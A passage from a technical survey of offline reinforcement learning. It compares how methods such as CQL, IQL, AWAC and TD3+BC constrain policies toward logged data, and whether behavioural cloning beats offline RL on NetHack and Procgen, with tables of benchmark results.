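CQL, AWAC, IQL and TD3+BC all keep the learned policy near the logged policy, but in different senses. The literature uses at least five notions of closeness, which differ in how much they let rewards influence the learned policy.

A density limit caps the distance between the learned action probabilities and the logged ones, as AWAC's derivation does with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. TD3+BC's squared-error term is a softer version of this limit. A support limit is looser and allows the policy to choose any action whose logged probability exceeds a small threshold, at any frequency. In-sample learning restricts the computation instead of the policy, using only logged actions to train the Q-function and compute the policy loss. One-step RL estimates the Q-function of the logged policy, improves on that policy once, and stops. A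 value penalty such as CQL's lowers the Q-values of rare actions without formally constraining the policy.

In practice, methods combine these, and researchers classify them differently. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, classify CQL and TD3+BC as density methods and IQL as in-sample learning. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classifies IQL as a one-step method, although IQL's value updates aim at the best logged action and can improve the policy over many steps.

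### A log spread evenly over ten actions

Suppose a state has ten actions, the log plays each of them 10% of the time, and one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn nothing. A clone earns 0.1 on average. The best policy always plays the good action. That action is common in the log, but the policy's divergence from the log is still $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$. A density limit of 0.1 on this divergence lets a policy play the good action at most 26% of the time. A limit of 0.5 allows 49%, and a limit of 1 allows 69%. A support limit with a threshold below 0.1 allows 100%.

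Mao and colleagues prove a general ceiling of this kind. If the KL divergence is at most $2\epsilon$ in every state and rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the policy's return exceeds that of the logged policy by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}.$$

So a poor log can limit a policy even if the log contains excellent actions. But the formula is of little use in practical settings, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ its value exceeds the largest possible return, $100R_{\max}$, unless the divergence is below about 0.00005.

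In-sample learning can find the good action among the ten, but how often the policy plays it depends on the policy step. Weighted cloning plays it 23% of the time at a temperature of 1 and over 99% at 0.1. CQL's penalty treats all ten actions alike because they are equally common in the log. With $\alpha = 1$ and accurate targets, the good action keeps the highest Q-value, although that value falls from 1 to about 0.51.

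One-step RL gets this state right too, but it can go wrong one decision earlier. Suppose the previous choice is between stopping, for a reward of 0.3, and entering the ten-action state. Entering is worth only 0.1 under the logged policy, so after one round of improvement the policy stops. A second round would make it enter, because the improved policy earns 1 after entering.

A support limit leaves the policy free to choose an action whose value is overestimated. If all ten actions were equally good and each reward had noise with a standard deviation of 1, then after two tries of each action, the best-looking one would be overestimated by about 1.1 on average. A density limit would reduce the effect of such errors.

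### A log from a script

Suppose a nearly deterministic script produced the log, so that each state comes with one action. The following points come from the definitions, not from experiments. Moving any probability to another action makes the KL divergence infinite. In-sample learning has no other action in the support to compare with the logged one. One-step RL still needs some constraint on its improvement step, and any of these constraints brings the policy back to the script's actions. CQL's penalty keeps lowering the estimated value of every unlogged action.

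When the log contains only one action per state, every notion of staying close to the logged policy reduces to cloning, whatever the rewards are. In weighted cloning, for example, $w \log \pi(a|s)$ is largest when $\pi(a|s) = 1$, for any positive weight $w$. If the value estimates are exact, the weights equal 1, because $V(s) = Q(s,a)$ and the advantage is zero.

A neural network shares its parameters across states, so weighted cloning can still differ from plain cloning. Suppose the network cannot distinguish two equally common states, and the script goes left in one, with a Q-value of 1, and right in the other, with a Q-value of 0. The network's $V$ is then 0.5 for both. At a temperature of 0.5, weighted cloning goes left 88% of the time, while plain cloning goes left half the time. The extra weight on left helps if going left works in both states, but does harm if the first Q-value was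 higher only because the first state was more favourable.

With continuous actions, TD3+BC can also move away from the script's action in the direction that increases $Q$, even though the log has no evidence from that state that this helps. A script that relies on memory or random numbers may look like a mixture of actions to a policy that observes only the current state, which again gives the policy several logged actions to choose between.

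### Probabilities or support

The evenly spread log is essentially the example with which Kumar and colleagues made the case for support limits in 2019. If the logged policy is close to uniform, they argue, a policy that must resemble it will behave randomly even when the data suffice to learn a good one. They also bound the long-run gap between the learned and the optimal values when backups may use only policies from a set $\Pi$:

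$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,\delta(s,a)\Big] + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,G(\Pi)\right].$$

Here $\delta$ bounds the error of a single backup, $C(\Pi)$ measures how far policies in $\Pi$ can stray from the logged states, and $G(\Pi)$ is the value lost because the best policy may lie outside $\Pi$. Enlarging $\Pi$ raises $C$ and lowers $G$, and a support threshold adjusts both with one number.

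Their method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), approximates the support limit with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of sampled actions. With only a few samples, MMD roughly compares the supports of the two distributions. On logs from half-trained policies, BEAR clearly beat both TD3 and BCQ, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed in 2018. BCQ often performed about as well as plain cloning. Replacing MMD with a KL limit gave worse results on these logs, even after hand-tuning, though KL did well on near-optimal data.

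Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, could not confirm the advantage of support matching. They built a common framework, BRAC (behaviour regularised actor-critic), and changed one component at a time on 20 logs from four simulated robots. MMD, two ways of computing the KL divergence, and the Wasserstein distance (how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another) all scored about the same. Two other divergences designed for support matching brought no clear benefit. In their runs, MMD almost never fell below BEAR's recommended threshold, so the multiplier on the constraint kept rising and BEAR in effect applied a heavy penalty.

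Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues searched six learning rates and five penalty strengths for each variant, and when they reused MMD's best settings for KL, KL wrongly looked worse. They also suspect that they could not have seen the difference in their logs, because noise in the logged policy mostly varies the states rather than the actions taken in the same state. They expect support matching to matter more in small state spaces or in one-decision problems such as the ten-action example. BRAC is good evidence that the choice of divergence matters little on logs of this kind, but it is weak evidence about logs with many different actions in each state.

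### Improving once and stopping

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested whether repeated policy improvement helps by comparing a single regularised improvement step with two ways of repeating it. The multi-step version trains each round to convergence, and the iterative version alternates single gradient updates of the Q-function and the policy, as most offline methods do. All three versions in this table use the same KL penalty, with its strength tuned over six values, and the results are averaged over ten training runs.

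| Log | Cloning | One step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 49.8 | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 70.2 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 2.2 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random | 2.6 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |
| Walker2d, random | 0.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

One step wins on the medium logs and mostly loses on the random ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons for the failures of repeated improvement. A policy far from the log is hard to evaluate, even with fresh data. And when every round reuses the same data, the policy learns to exploit the Q-function's errors. If the error $e(s,a)$ made in each backup depends only on the log, the estimate becomes

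$$\hat{Q}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

so the errors act like extra rewards, and each round of improvement collects more of them. To check this on HalfCheetah, they trained new Q-functions on separate data. These did not share the overestimation, which points to reuse of the data as its source.

Random logs cover many actions, which keeps the errors smaller, and the policy that produced them is so poor that its Q-function carries little information about what a good policy could earn. The earlier choice between entering and stopping has the same structure. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and medium HalfCheetah data, surprisingly little medium data was enough for the one-step method to outperform the iterative one.

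One-step RL also looks less impressive on tasks that require stitching trajectories together. *Know Your Boundaries* (Goo and Niekum, 2022) lists a combined score of 125 for one-step RL on the six AntMaze datasets, a third of IQL's score.

### When a value penalty amounts to one step

CQL and one-step RL look very different, but under some conditions they are the same. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for a critic with a cross-entropy loss and a CQL-like penalty on $\log(Q+1)$. For an action with logged probability $\mu$, learned probability $\pi$ and target $y$, a penalty weight of 1 makes the combined loss

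$$-\mu\,y\log Q + (\mu\,y + \pi)\log(Q+1).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $Q = y\,\mu/\pi$. The next backup averages these values over the learned policy, and the $\pi$ cancels:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\frac{y(s,a)\,\mu(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)} = \sum_a \mu(a|s)\,y(s,a).$$

So the targets reflect the value of the logged policy, however far the learned policy has moved from it. At convergence $Q = Q^\mu\,\mu/\pi$. The policy then maximises the average of $\log Q^\mu + \log\mu - \log\pi$, which is one-step RL with a KL penalty.

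The proof assumes a table of positive Q-values, exact targets, a penalty weight of exactly 1 and training that reaches equilibrium. CQL uses a squared loss and penalises $Q$ directly, so Eysenbach and colleagues tested whether it still resembles one-step RL. In a small gridworld built to make one-step RL fail, CQL with a weight of 10 also steered away from the high-reward state. With a small weight, it behaved like Q-learning. Across 100 similar gridworlds, CQL and one-step RL agreed well above chance in most cases, counting only states where CQL's action was not optimal.

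On four D4RL logs, CQL's actions moved closer to the logged ones during training, although its policy objective has no term for this. The measurement leaves out CQL's initial cloning phase, and on the medium-replay log the distance eventually grew again. An explicit penalty on the policy still produced a squared distance about a third of CQL's. CQL does resemble a one-step method at moderate weights, but its large lead over cloning on AntMaze would be hard to explain if it always reduced to one.

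### Cloning the logged policy explicitly

To apply a support limit, a method must identify which actions the log supports. In continuous action spaces, this requires cloning the logged policy first. Goo and Niekum argue that earlier attempts gave disappointing results because their clones were too crude. Their method, action-restricted Q-learning (ARQ), trains a score-based generative model, of the kind used for images, on the logged actions. It draws 30 candidate actions per state, discards those with a likelihood below $e^{-5}$, and takes the highest Q-value among the rest, or a slightly lower-ranked one for stability.

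Their ablations include one version that uses only the generative clone and another that adds the Q-function of the logged policy, which makes it a one-step method. The scores are summed over the logs in each group.

| D4RL tasks | Plain cloning | Generative clone | Clone + one step | ARQ | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | 739 | 639 | 911 | 947 | 996 | 1,007 |
| Adroit hand | 105 | 116 | 160 | 161 | 94 | 118 |
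| Kitchen | 155 | 170 | 186 | 204 | 145 | 160 |
| AntMaze | 100 | 121 | 215 | 327 | 304 | 378 |
| Total | 1,099 | 1,046 | 1,472 | 1,639 | 1,538 | 1,663 |

The "necessity" of explicit cloning in the paper's subtitle is a stronger claim than these results support. IQL, which never models the logged policy separately, has the higher total. ARQ's advantage is concentrated on the hand and kitchen tasks, where the clone plus one step already achieves most of that advantage. When Goo and Niekum distilled ARQ's Q-function into a separate policy network by weighted cloning, the kitchen score fell to 126 and the AntMaze score rose to 416. How the method turned values into actions mattered at least as much as how it handled the support.

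On Robomimic, a set of robot-arm tasks with many human demonstrations, ARQ scored 750 in total, against 342 for IQL and 281 for CQL. Plain cloning achieved most of ARQ's score, reaching 701 when its best training checkpoint was chosen afterwards.

Support limits are also sensitive to errors in the clone. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a penalty that is zero inside the support and jumps to a fixed value at the boundary. A small error in the estimated density can therefore switch the penalty on or off. The method uses a diffusion model to estimate the density more accurately.

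### Loosening the constraint

Recent work tries to avoid committing to one notion. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, write several of them as one formula. With temperature $\lambda$ and an exponent $\kappa$ on the logged probabilities (their notation differs), the ideal policy is

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \mu(a|s)^{\kappa}\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

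In the three-action state from the previous section, the logged probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the Q-values are 0, 1 and 2, and the temperature is 1.

| $\kappa$ | Probabilities | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | Support limit |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | KL limit, as in AWAC |
| 2 | 0.53, 0.36, 0.11 | Between KL and imitation |
| 5 | 0.92, 0.08, 0.00 | Imitation of the commonest action |

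Han and colleagues call the far end weighted cloning, but it converges on the most common action instead of reproducing the logged probabilities. On the uniform ten-action log, $\kappa$ has no effect, and only the temperature determines how often the policy plays the good action. Han and colleagues' algorithm adjusts $\kappa$ during training, raising it when the policy's actions become too improbable under a fitted model of the log.

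Mao and colleagues avoid modelling the logged policy by allowing any action within a certain distance of a logged one. The allowed distance is smaller around logged actions with high advantages and larger around poor ones. This gives the learned policy some freedom even when the log comes from a scripted policy with continuous actions, provided that the Q-function extrapolates well over short distances.

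*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the actions that the policy imitates. The cloning term never vanishes, so it keeps pulling the policy towards bad logged actions even after the Q-function assigns higher values to better ones. Suppose $Q = -a^2$, so the best action is 0, but every logged action is 2. A policy that maximises $wQ - (a-2)^2$ chooses $2/(1+w)$, which is 1 for $w = 1$ and never reaches 0 for any finite $w$.

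Proximal action replacement starts halfway through training. For each logged action, it compares two directions from the policy's current output, one towards the logged action and one towards the action of a slowly updated copy of the policy. If the second direction aligns better with the gradient of $Q$, the policy imitates the copy's action instead of the logged one. The copy's action gets less weight when its Q-value is far from the average for that state, because the estimate may then be unreliable.

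Across nine walking-robot logs, the replacement raised TD3+BC's average from 75.3 to 87.7 and IQL's from 77.0 to 82.0. Without the protective weight, TD3+BC's average dropped to 74.3, mostly because of lower scores on the medium-expert logs. Discarding logged actions that pointed the wrong way, without substituting new ones, gave 78.7. On two kitchen logs, TD3+BC improved from 0 to 20, less than half of plain cloning's score in Goo and Niekum's table.

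The same experiments include selective state-adaptive regularisation (SSAR), a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues that adapts the strength of the cloning term to the state. SSAR averaged 89.1 on the walking robots, compared with 75.3 for TD3+BC, and adding action replacement to SSAR raised its average by only 1.8 points. Much of the gain from both methods may therefore come from correcting the same problem, an overly rigid cloning term.

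Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, train a chain of policies and deploy the last. The first is constrained to stay close to the logged actions, and each later one to stay close to its predecessor. They keep the total allowance for moving away from the log fixed and divide it equally among the steps. At small allowances, a chain of four policies scored about the same as ordinary TD3+BC, 69.1 against 66.6 on average. At intermediate ones, equivalent to TD3+BC constants $c$ between 3 and 20, it scored 79.9 against 41.9.

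Moving the centre does not seem to be the reason. When Choi and colleagues tied all the later policies to the first one instead, the average changed by less than a point. Dividing the allowance also changes the critic, because the first policy supplies the next actions for the critic's targets. The first policy stayed closer to the logged actions than TD3+BC's did, while the deployed policy moved further from them. A method can stay close to the log when it learns its values and much less close when it acts, so one measure of distance from the log cannot describe both.

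## Cloning against offline RL on NetHack

CQL and IQL score higher than cloning on D4RL as a whole, though cloning wins on some of the logs. But on NetHack, which is far harder, cloning beat both by a wide margin in 2022. A year later, Kurenkov and colleagues again found no offline method that outperformed cloning on the game, and they suspected that the methods that worked at all were mostly cloning.

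### The game and the log

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that runs in a text terminal. The player starts as one of 13 kinds of character, such as a monk or a wizard, and has to work down through the dungeon, find an amulet and carry it back out. Researchers use the game through the NetHack Learning Environment, in which a program chooses one of 121 actions at each step. The usual reward is the change in the game's score.

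NetHack generates a new dungeon for every run, so a policy cannot memorise a route. The screen shows only part of the situation, and the best move may depend on something that happened a thousand steps earlier. According to *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, a winning game can take up to hundreds of thousands of steps, so it is hard to work out which actions led to success.

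*Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the NetHack Learning Dataset. It includes 1.5 million human games, recorded without the players' keypresses or rewards, so neither cloning nor offline RL can use them directly. For those methods, the dataset has about 3.5 billion steps from 109,545 games played by a bot called AutoAscend, with every keypress and score.

AutoAscend, a bot with no neural network, won the 2021 NetHack Challenge with a mean score nearly five times that of the best neural agent. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) describes its controller, which switches between eleven hand-written strategies, including fighting monsters, choosing safe food and exploring. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the bot stays on the first dungeon level until its character reaches experience level 8, and then descends quickly.

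The bot's games in the log have a mean score of 10,105, a median score of 5,422 and a median length of 28,181 steps. By mean score, it would rank in the top 15% of the human players in the dataset. But it never won a game, so the log contains no examples of how a winning game ends.

Because one program played every game, differences in score come mostly from the starting character, the dungeon and luck. Average scores range from about 3,800 for gnomish healers to 26,100 for one type of human Valkyrie. The rewards in such a log are therefore a noisy guide to which actions were good. Cloning doesn't use them, because it learns to predict the recorded keypresses directly.

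### The 2022 comparison

Hambro and colleagues trained every method with the same kind of network, which encodes the screen and passes the result to an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries memory from step to step. They trained for 1.5 billion steps, repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, and evaluated every policy on 1,024 new games. One set of experiments used all the characters, and another used only human monks, which are among the easiest to play.

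They also ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online algorithm that learns from its own games. Another version, PPO plus cloning, adds a cloning loss on AutoAscend's games. The table shows mean scores.

| Method | All characters | Human monk |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DQN | 0 | 0 |
| CQL | 33 | 56 |
| IQL | 160 | 201 |
| Cloning | 554 | 1,058 |
| Online PPO | 868 | 2,046 |
| Online PPO plus cloning | 1,282 | 2,809 |
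| AutoAscend (the log) | 10,105 | 17,274 |

Cloning scored 3.5 times as much as IQL on all characters and 5.3 times as much on monks. Offline DQN did no better than random key presses. It has no protection against inflated values for unseen actions, and because NetHack has 121 actions, many are unseen at every step.

The PPO results show that the score is a useful training signal when a policy can try actions in the game. PPO never saw the log, yet it beat the clone, and adding the cloning loss raised its score by another 37% on monks and 48% on all characters. The offline methods had the log and the rewards, but could not test the actions they estimated to be best. Hambro and colleagues suggest that cloning won because its training signal is denser and less noisy than that of RL. They also point to earlier evidence that offline RL does badly in environments with a lot of randomness. They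 did not run experiments to separate these two plausible explanations.

A bug in the evaluation script inflated all the scores in an earlier version of the paper by a roughly constant factor. After the correction, the scores on all characters fell by a little over half for cloning, from 1,220 to 554, and for IQL, from 341 to 160. CQL fell from 704 to 33, far more than the bug can explain. Hambro and colleagues had deleted the trained CQL, IQL and offline DQN policies and had to retrain them, so the second set of CQL runs probably went much worse than the first. CQL was ahead of IQL in the earlier version and is behind it in the corrected one. Cloning beat both in each version, but the size of CQL's deficit is unreliable.

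### Katakomba

Kurenkov and colleagues built Katakomba in 2023 so that such comparisons would need fewer resources and be more reliable. They split AutoAscend's games into 38 datasets, one for each permitted combination of role, race and alignment (the character's moral allegiance). The datasets average about 680 games, sampled across the range of scores, and each contains between 13 and 34 million steps.

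On each dataset they trained cloning, CQL, IQL, AWAC and REM, all with LSTM networks, for 500,000 gradient steps, or about 20 passes through the data. They used three random seeds and played 50 games with each final policy, for a total of 5,700 games per algorithm across all datasets. Averages over a few runs can mislead in NetHack because a handful of games score far higher than the rest. One dwarvish Valkyrie game reached 1,136,591 points, against a mean of 23,474 for that character. So they compared full score distributions and estimated how often one algorithm beats another.

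Scores are normalised so that the bot's mean on the same dataset is 100, and no algorithm averaged as much as 6. Cloning, CQL, IQL and AWAC performed about equally well, and REM scored zero. Only about 5% of games reached a score of around 20, and most training runs produced policies that never got past the first dungeon level.

The two studies agree closely on cloning. In the corrected results of Hambro and colleagues, clones earned 5.5% of the bot's average score on all characters and 6.1% on monks. Kurenkov and colleagues report that they tried to reproduce the 2022 scores and could not come close. The evaluation bug may be the reason, since the uncorrected scores for cloning were 10% to 12% of the bot's.

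The studies disagree on CQL and IQL, which were both far behind cloning in 2022 but level with it in Katakomba. CQL's settings changed a lot between the two, as the sweep below shows. IQL used the same expectile (0.8) and temperature (1.0) in both, so its improvement must come from something else, such as the smaller datasets or the different code.

The amount of tuning varied between algorithms. Kurenkov and colleagues took the settings for cloning and IQL from the 2022 study, used the IQL settings for AWAC, and took the settings for REM from its original Atari paper. They report doing their own search for settings only for CQL.

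Some of the shared settings also limited what any value function could learn. The discount factor was 0.999, so a reward 10,000 steps away counted for almost nothing, and AutoAscend's typical game is nearly three times that long. The training code also clipped every reward to between −10 and 10, so a step that earned 500 points counted the same as one that earned 10. The choice of reward still mattered. Every offline RL method failed completely when Kurenkov and colleagues did not use the change in score as the reward, which suggests that the methods were not ignoring rewards.

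### The CQL sweep

Most papers multiply CQL's penalty by the weight $\alpha$. Kurenkov and colleagues multiply the TD loss by it instead, so when $\alpha$ is small, the objective is mostly the penalty, which for discrete actions is the cloning loss. They tried eight values of $\alpha$ and averaged the game score over three seeds. The middle column shows the penalty's weight relative to the TD loss for each value.

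| TD weight $\alpha$ | Penalty weight / TD weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.59 ± 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 14.04 ± 10.29 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 226.55 ± 196.45 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 32.42 ± 43.69 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 395.56 ± 139.92 |
| 0.0005 | 2,000 | 396.50 ± 39.35 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 526.72 ± 71.37 |

Scores range from about half a point to more than 500 and are generally higher at smaller weights. The trend is not smooth, since 0.05 scored seven times as high as 0.01, and 0.5 scored lower than 1.0. The spread at 0.05 is almost as large as the score itself, so three seeds are too few to rank neighbouring settings, though they are enough to show that the three smallest weights beat the three largest.

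The best TD weight is the smallest one tested, so a smaller one might have done better. The sweep also has no run with a TD weight of zero, which would be pure cloning, so it cannot show whether the smallest weight helped, hurt or made no difference.

The paper does not name the dataset behind the sweep. Howuhh (2023) posted a public training log, *small_scale_cql_chaotic_lstm_sweep-v1*, in the project's workspace. It records a CQL run with $\alpha = 1$ on neutral human monks for 250,000 steps, half the length of the main experiments. If that run belongs to the same sweep, the best score of 526.72 is about 3% of the bot's mean for this character.

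Even at the smallest TD weight, 0.0001, the TD loss could have had a substantial effect at the start of training, because its size also depends on the Q-values. AutoAscend earns about 0.3 points per step on average, so with a discount factor of 0.999 its Q-values would average roughly 300 before clipping. An error of 300, squared and multiplied by 0.0001, is 9, while the cloning loss of a policy that guesses uniformly among 121 actions is only 4.8. At a weight of 1, the TD loss would have dominated the cloning loss, which fits the near-zero scores at the top of the table.

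This probably also explains part of CQL's poor result in 2022. Hambro and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10, so neither loss had more than ten times the weight of the other. In Katakomba's sweep, the settings within that range scored 14 or less. Penalty weights between 0.5 and 4 had worked well on Atari, but they seem far too small for NetHack.

REM, the only algorithm without a policy constraint, was also the only one that failed completely. The others had very similar distributions of scores, and CQL worked best when its loss was closest to cloning. Kurenkov and colleagues call these results "a hint" that the methods with non-zero scores "rely primarily on behavioral cloning in one form or another". The experiments were not designed to test that idea, and a later section examines the objections to it.

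### Better clones of the same bot

These comparisons date from 2022 and 2023 and used fairly small networks. Since then, much of the progress in learning from AutoAscend's games has come from copying the bot more accurately.

Piterbarg and colleagues reran AutoAscend for 3.2 billion steps and recorded which of its eleven strategies chose each action. One part of their hierarchical clone predicts the current strategy, and a separate small network for each strategy predicts the action. They trained every model for 48 hours on one GPU with six seeds and tested it on all character roles.

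The strategy labels raised the mean score of an LSTM clone from 658 to 931. Enlarging the plain clone's output network did not help, so the gain did not come from extra parameters. A clone that combined an LSTM with a transformer scored 1,318 without the labels and 1,151 with them. Piterbarg and colleagues suggest that the labels help networks that underfit the data and hurt those that overfit it. Their best policy, an LSTM with strategy labels trained with both cloning and online PPO, scored 1,551, while the bot scored 8,556.

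The clones also died much sooner than the bot. On average, the best of the six plain LSTM clones survived 5,351 game turns and reached dungeon level 1.11, while AutoAscend survived 19,586 turns and reached level 3.10. A clone that dies this early rarely reaches the stage where the bot starts to descend, so it has little chance to use what it learned from the later parts of the log.

Piterbarg and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not close the gap. Their models' scores levelled off at around 1,000 as they increased the data from 10 games to 100,000, and a transformer with 99 million parameters did worse than one with 51 million.

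Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) got much better results by scaling up cloning in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*. They trained NetHack clones with between 200,000 and 200 million parameters and found the best model size for each computing budget. Cloning loss and game score both improved smoothly with more computing power, and lower loss went with higher scores. The best score for a given budget comes from increasing model size and data at about the same rate, so ten times the computing power calls for roughly three times the parameters and three times the data.

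They then collected more games from the bot, bringing the log to about 55 billion steps, and trained a model of the size their formulas recommended, about 45 million parameters. Training took 6.5 days, and the model scored 7,784 playing as a human monk. The table compares this score with other results that Tuyls and colleagues list for the same character.

| Policy | Score on human monks |
|---|---|
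| LSTM clone (2022) | 1,058 |
| Transformer clone | 1,974 |
| Clone built on a pretrained language model | 4,504 |
| Scaled-up clone | 7,784 |
| Clone with online fine-tuning | 10,588 |
| AutoAscend | 17,274 |

The scaled-up clone scored more than seven times as much as the 2022 clone and 45% as much as the bot. The result comes from a single training run, so the exact score is uncertain, but the improvement is far larger than the variation between seeds in the earlier studies.

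Memory probably accounts for some of the difference from Piterbarg and colleagues' results. Their transformer saw 64 steps at a time, along with an LSTM's summary of the past. AutoAscend keeps a detailed record of what it has seen, and Tuyls and colleagues found that the cloning loss kept improving considerably until a model could look back over 4,096 steps. Adding the character's inventory also helped, since the bot uses it but the original log stores only what appeared on the screen. Even with these changes, Tuyls and colleagues' formulas predict that the score will level off well below the bot's, possibly because the clone still lacks some of the bot's information. The two groups disagree about how much scale can improve cloning, but both expect plain cloning to stop short of AutoAscend.

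The entry with online fine-tuning comes from *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), which took a clone trained by Tuyls's group and improved it with RL in the live game. The paper treats forgetting as the main difficulty, because a policy can lose the skills it copied once it trains on its own games. The best version used kickstarting, an extra loss that penalises the policy for moving away from the clone, and reached 61% of the bot's score. Staying close to the clone was therefore useful even with unlimited new experience, and learning from rewards improved a good deal on cloning alone.

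These later results add little to the comparison between cloning and offline RL. Tuyls and colleagues compared their clone, trained on 55 billion steps, with the 2022 scores for CQL and IQL, which came from the smaller log and the older LSTM network. The gap between the clone's 7,784 and IQL's 201 therefore reflects differences in scale, memory and extra inputs as well as method. A fair test would train CQL or IQL with the same transformer and data, and sweep the penalty weight all the way to pure cloning.

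Recent work has moved away from comparing cloning with offline RL on NetHack. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains language-model agents on the game with supervised fine-tuning and RL, using the change in score as the reward and a new random dungeon for each game. No offline RL result on AutoAscend's log seems to have replaced those of 2022 and 2023, so it is still unclear whether the logged rewards could improve today's best clones.

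## Cloning against offline RL in games, web shopping and robotics

NetHack combines several conditions that could favour cloning: every game takes place in a new dungeon, episodes run to tens of thousands of steps, and a single bot generated the whole log. Other benchmarks share only some of these conditions, so comparing them helps show which conditions matter. Cloning also does well on most of these benchmarks, but offline RL wins on some logs from trained programs of mixed skill and on a very large log of human StarCraft II games.

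### Procgen: one level or many

Procgen is a set of 16 simple two-dimensional video games. A program generates each level from a number called the seed. Researchers can therefore train on some levels and test on others that have the same rules but a different layout and appearance. The policy sees a small colour image and chooses among at most 15 actions.

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used Procgen to test how well offline methods perform on levels that are missing from the log. For each game they trained PPO, the online algorithm from the NetHack comparison, for 25 million steps on 200 levels. They then recorded a million transitions of the final policy playing those levels as the expert log. A second, mixed log takes half its data from an earlier version of the policy that scored half as much, so its average return is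 about three quarters of the expert log's.

Mediratta and colleagues trained cloning, BCQ, CQL, IQL and two transformers on each log. The Decision Transformer predicts the next action from the episode's history and the return still to come, which the user sets high at test time. The other transformer predicts actions from the history alone, so it is behavioural cloning with memory. All the models had about a million parameters. The researchers chose every method's settings by running the agents on the training levels and 50 validation levels, then tested on 100 new ones. The offline RL methods had more settings to search than cloning did, so a lack of tuning can't explain their results, as it might on NetHack.

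On the expert log, cloning beat the five other methods by a wide margin over five training runs. It was ahead on both the training levels and the new ones. On the mixed log, where the rewards can distinguish better play from worse, cloning still came first among the offline methods on new levels over three runs. PPO, which had learned by playing, beat every offline method on new levels.

Mediratta and colleagues then trained and tested on one level at a time, partly to check their code. With expert data, most methods did about as well as PPO on most games. With mixed data, offline RL matched or beat cloning on most games. On a second level, it matched or beat cloning on 9 of the 16 games, and was ahead on Bigfish, Fruitbot, Heist and Jumper. Because offline RL did well on single levels, a bug is unlikely to explain why the same code did worse than cloning when the log covered 200 levels.

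The single-level logs also had far more data per level. Each held 100,000 trajectories, while a million transitions spread over 200 levels is 5,000 per level. But data per level does not seem to be the main factor. When Mediratta and colleagues increased the expert log from 1 million to 10 million transitions without adding levels, scores on both training and new levels rose only slightly.

Adding levels helped much more. With the log fixed at a million transitions, they raised the number of levels from 200 to 100,000. Scores on the training levels barely changed, but scores on new levels rose for every method. They conclude that the diversity of the data matters more than its size. But they also trained a fresh PPO policy on each set of levels before recording it, so the logged policy changed too. A policy that has practised on 100,000 levels may play in a more general way that is easier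 to copy.

Mediratta and colleagues suggest that offline RL falls behind because it avoids actions that are not in the log. In an unfamiliar level this leads to poor choices, while a clone takes the action logged in the most similar state. This could explain why offline RL did worse on new levels, but it also did worse than cloning on the training levels, and on the mixed log the drop from training to new levels was similar for all methods. The offline RL methods seem to have had trouble learning from many levels in the first place.

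CQL approaches cloning at large penalty weights, so a wide enough search should bring it close to a tie. The Procgen search stopped at a weight of 8, far below the best setting in Katakomba's NetHack sweep. The Procgen result therefore shows that CQL does worse than cloning at ordinary settings, but not whether adding a little reward information to a clone would help.

Another log in the study resembles the Atari data on which REM did well, because it contains everything PPO experienced during training. On Procgen, every method did poorly on samples of this log, even with 10 million transitions. The Atari log covered a single fixed version of each game and had five times as many transitions per agent as Mediratta and colleagues used.

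### Learning inside a model of the game

A later comparison on offline Procgen gives a similar ranking, with one new method ahead of cloning. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used a million transitions per game from 200 levels, combining expert, half-trained and random play. They chose seven games partly because offline methods had done badly on them before, so the selection is biased against offline RL. The table shows mean returns on new levels over three runs.

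| Game | Cloning | Best of CQL, IQL and BCQ | Decision Transformer | World model, random starts | World model, chosen starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
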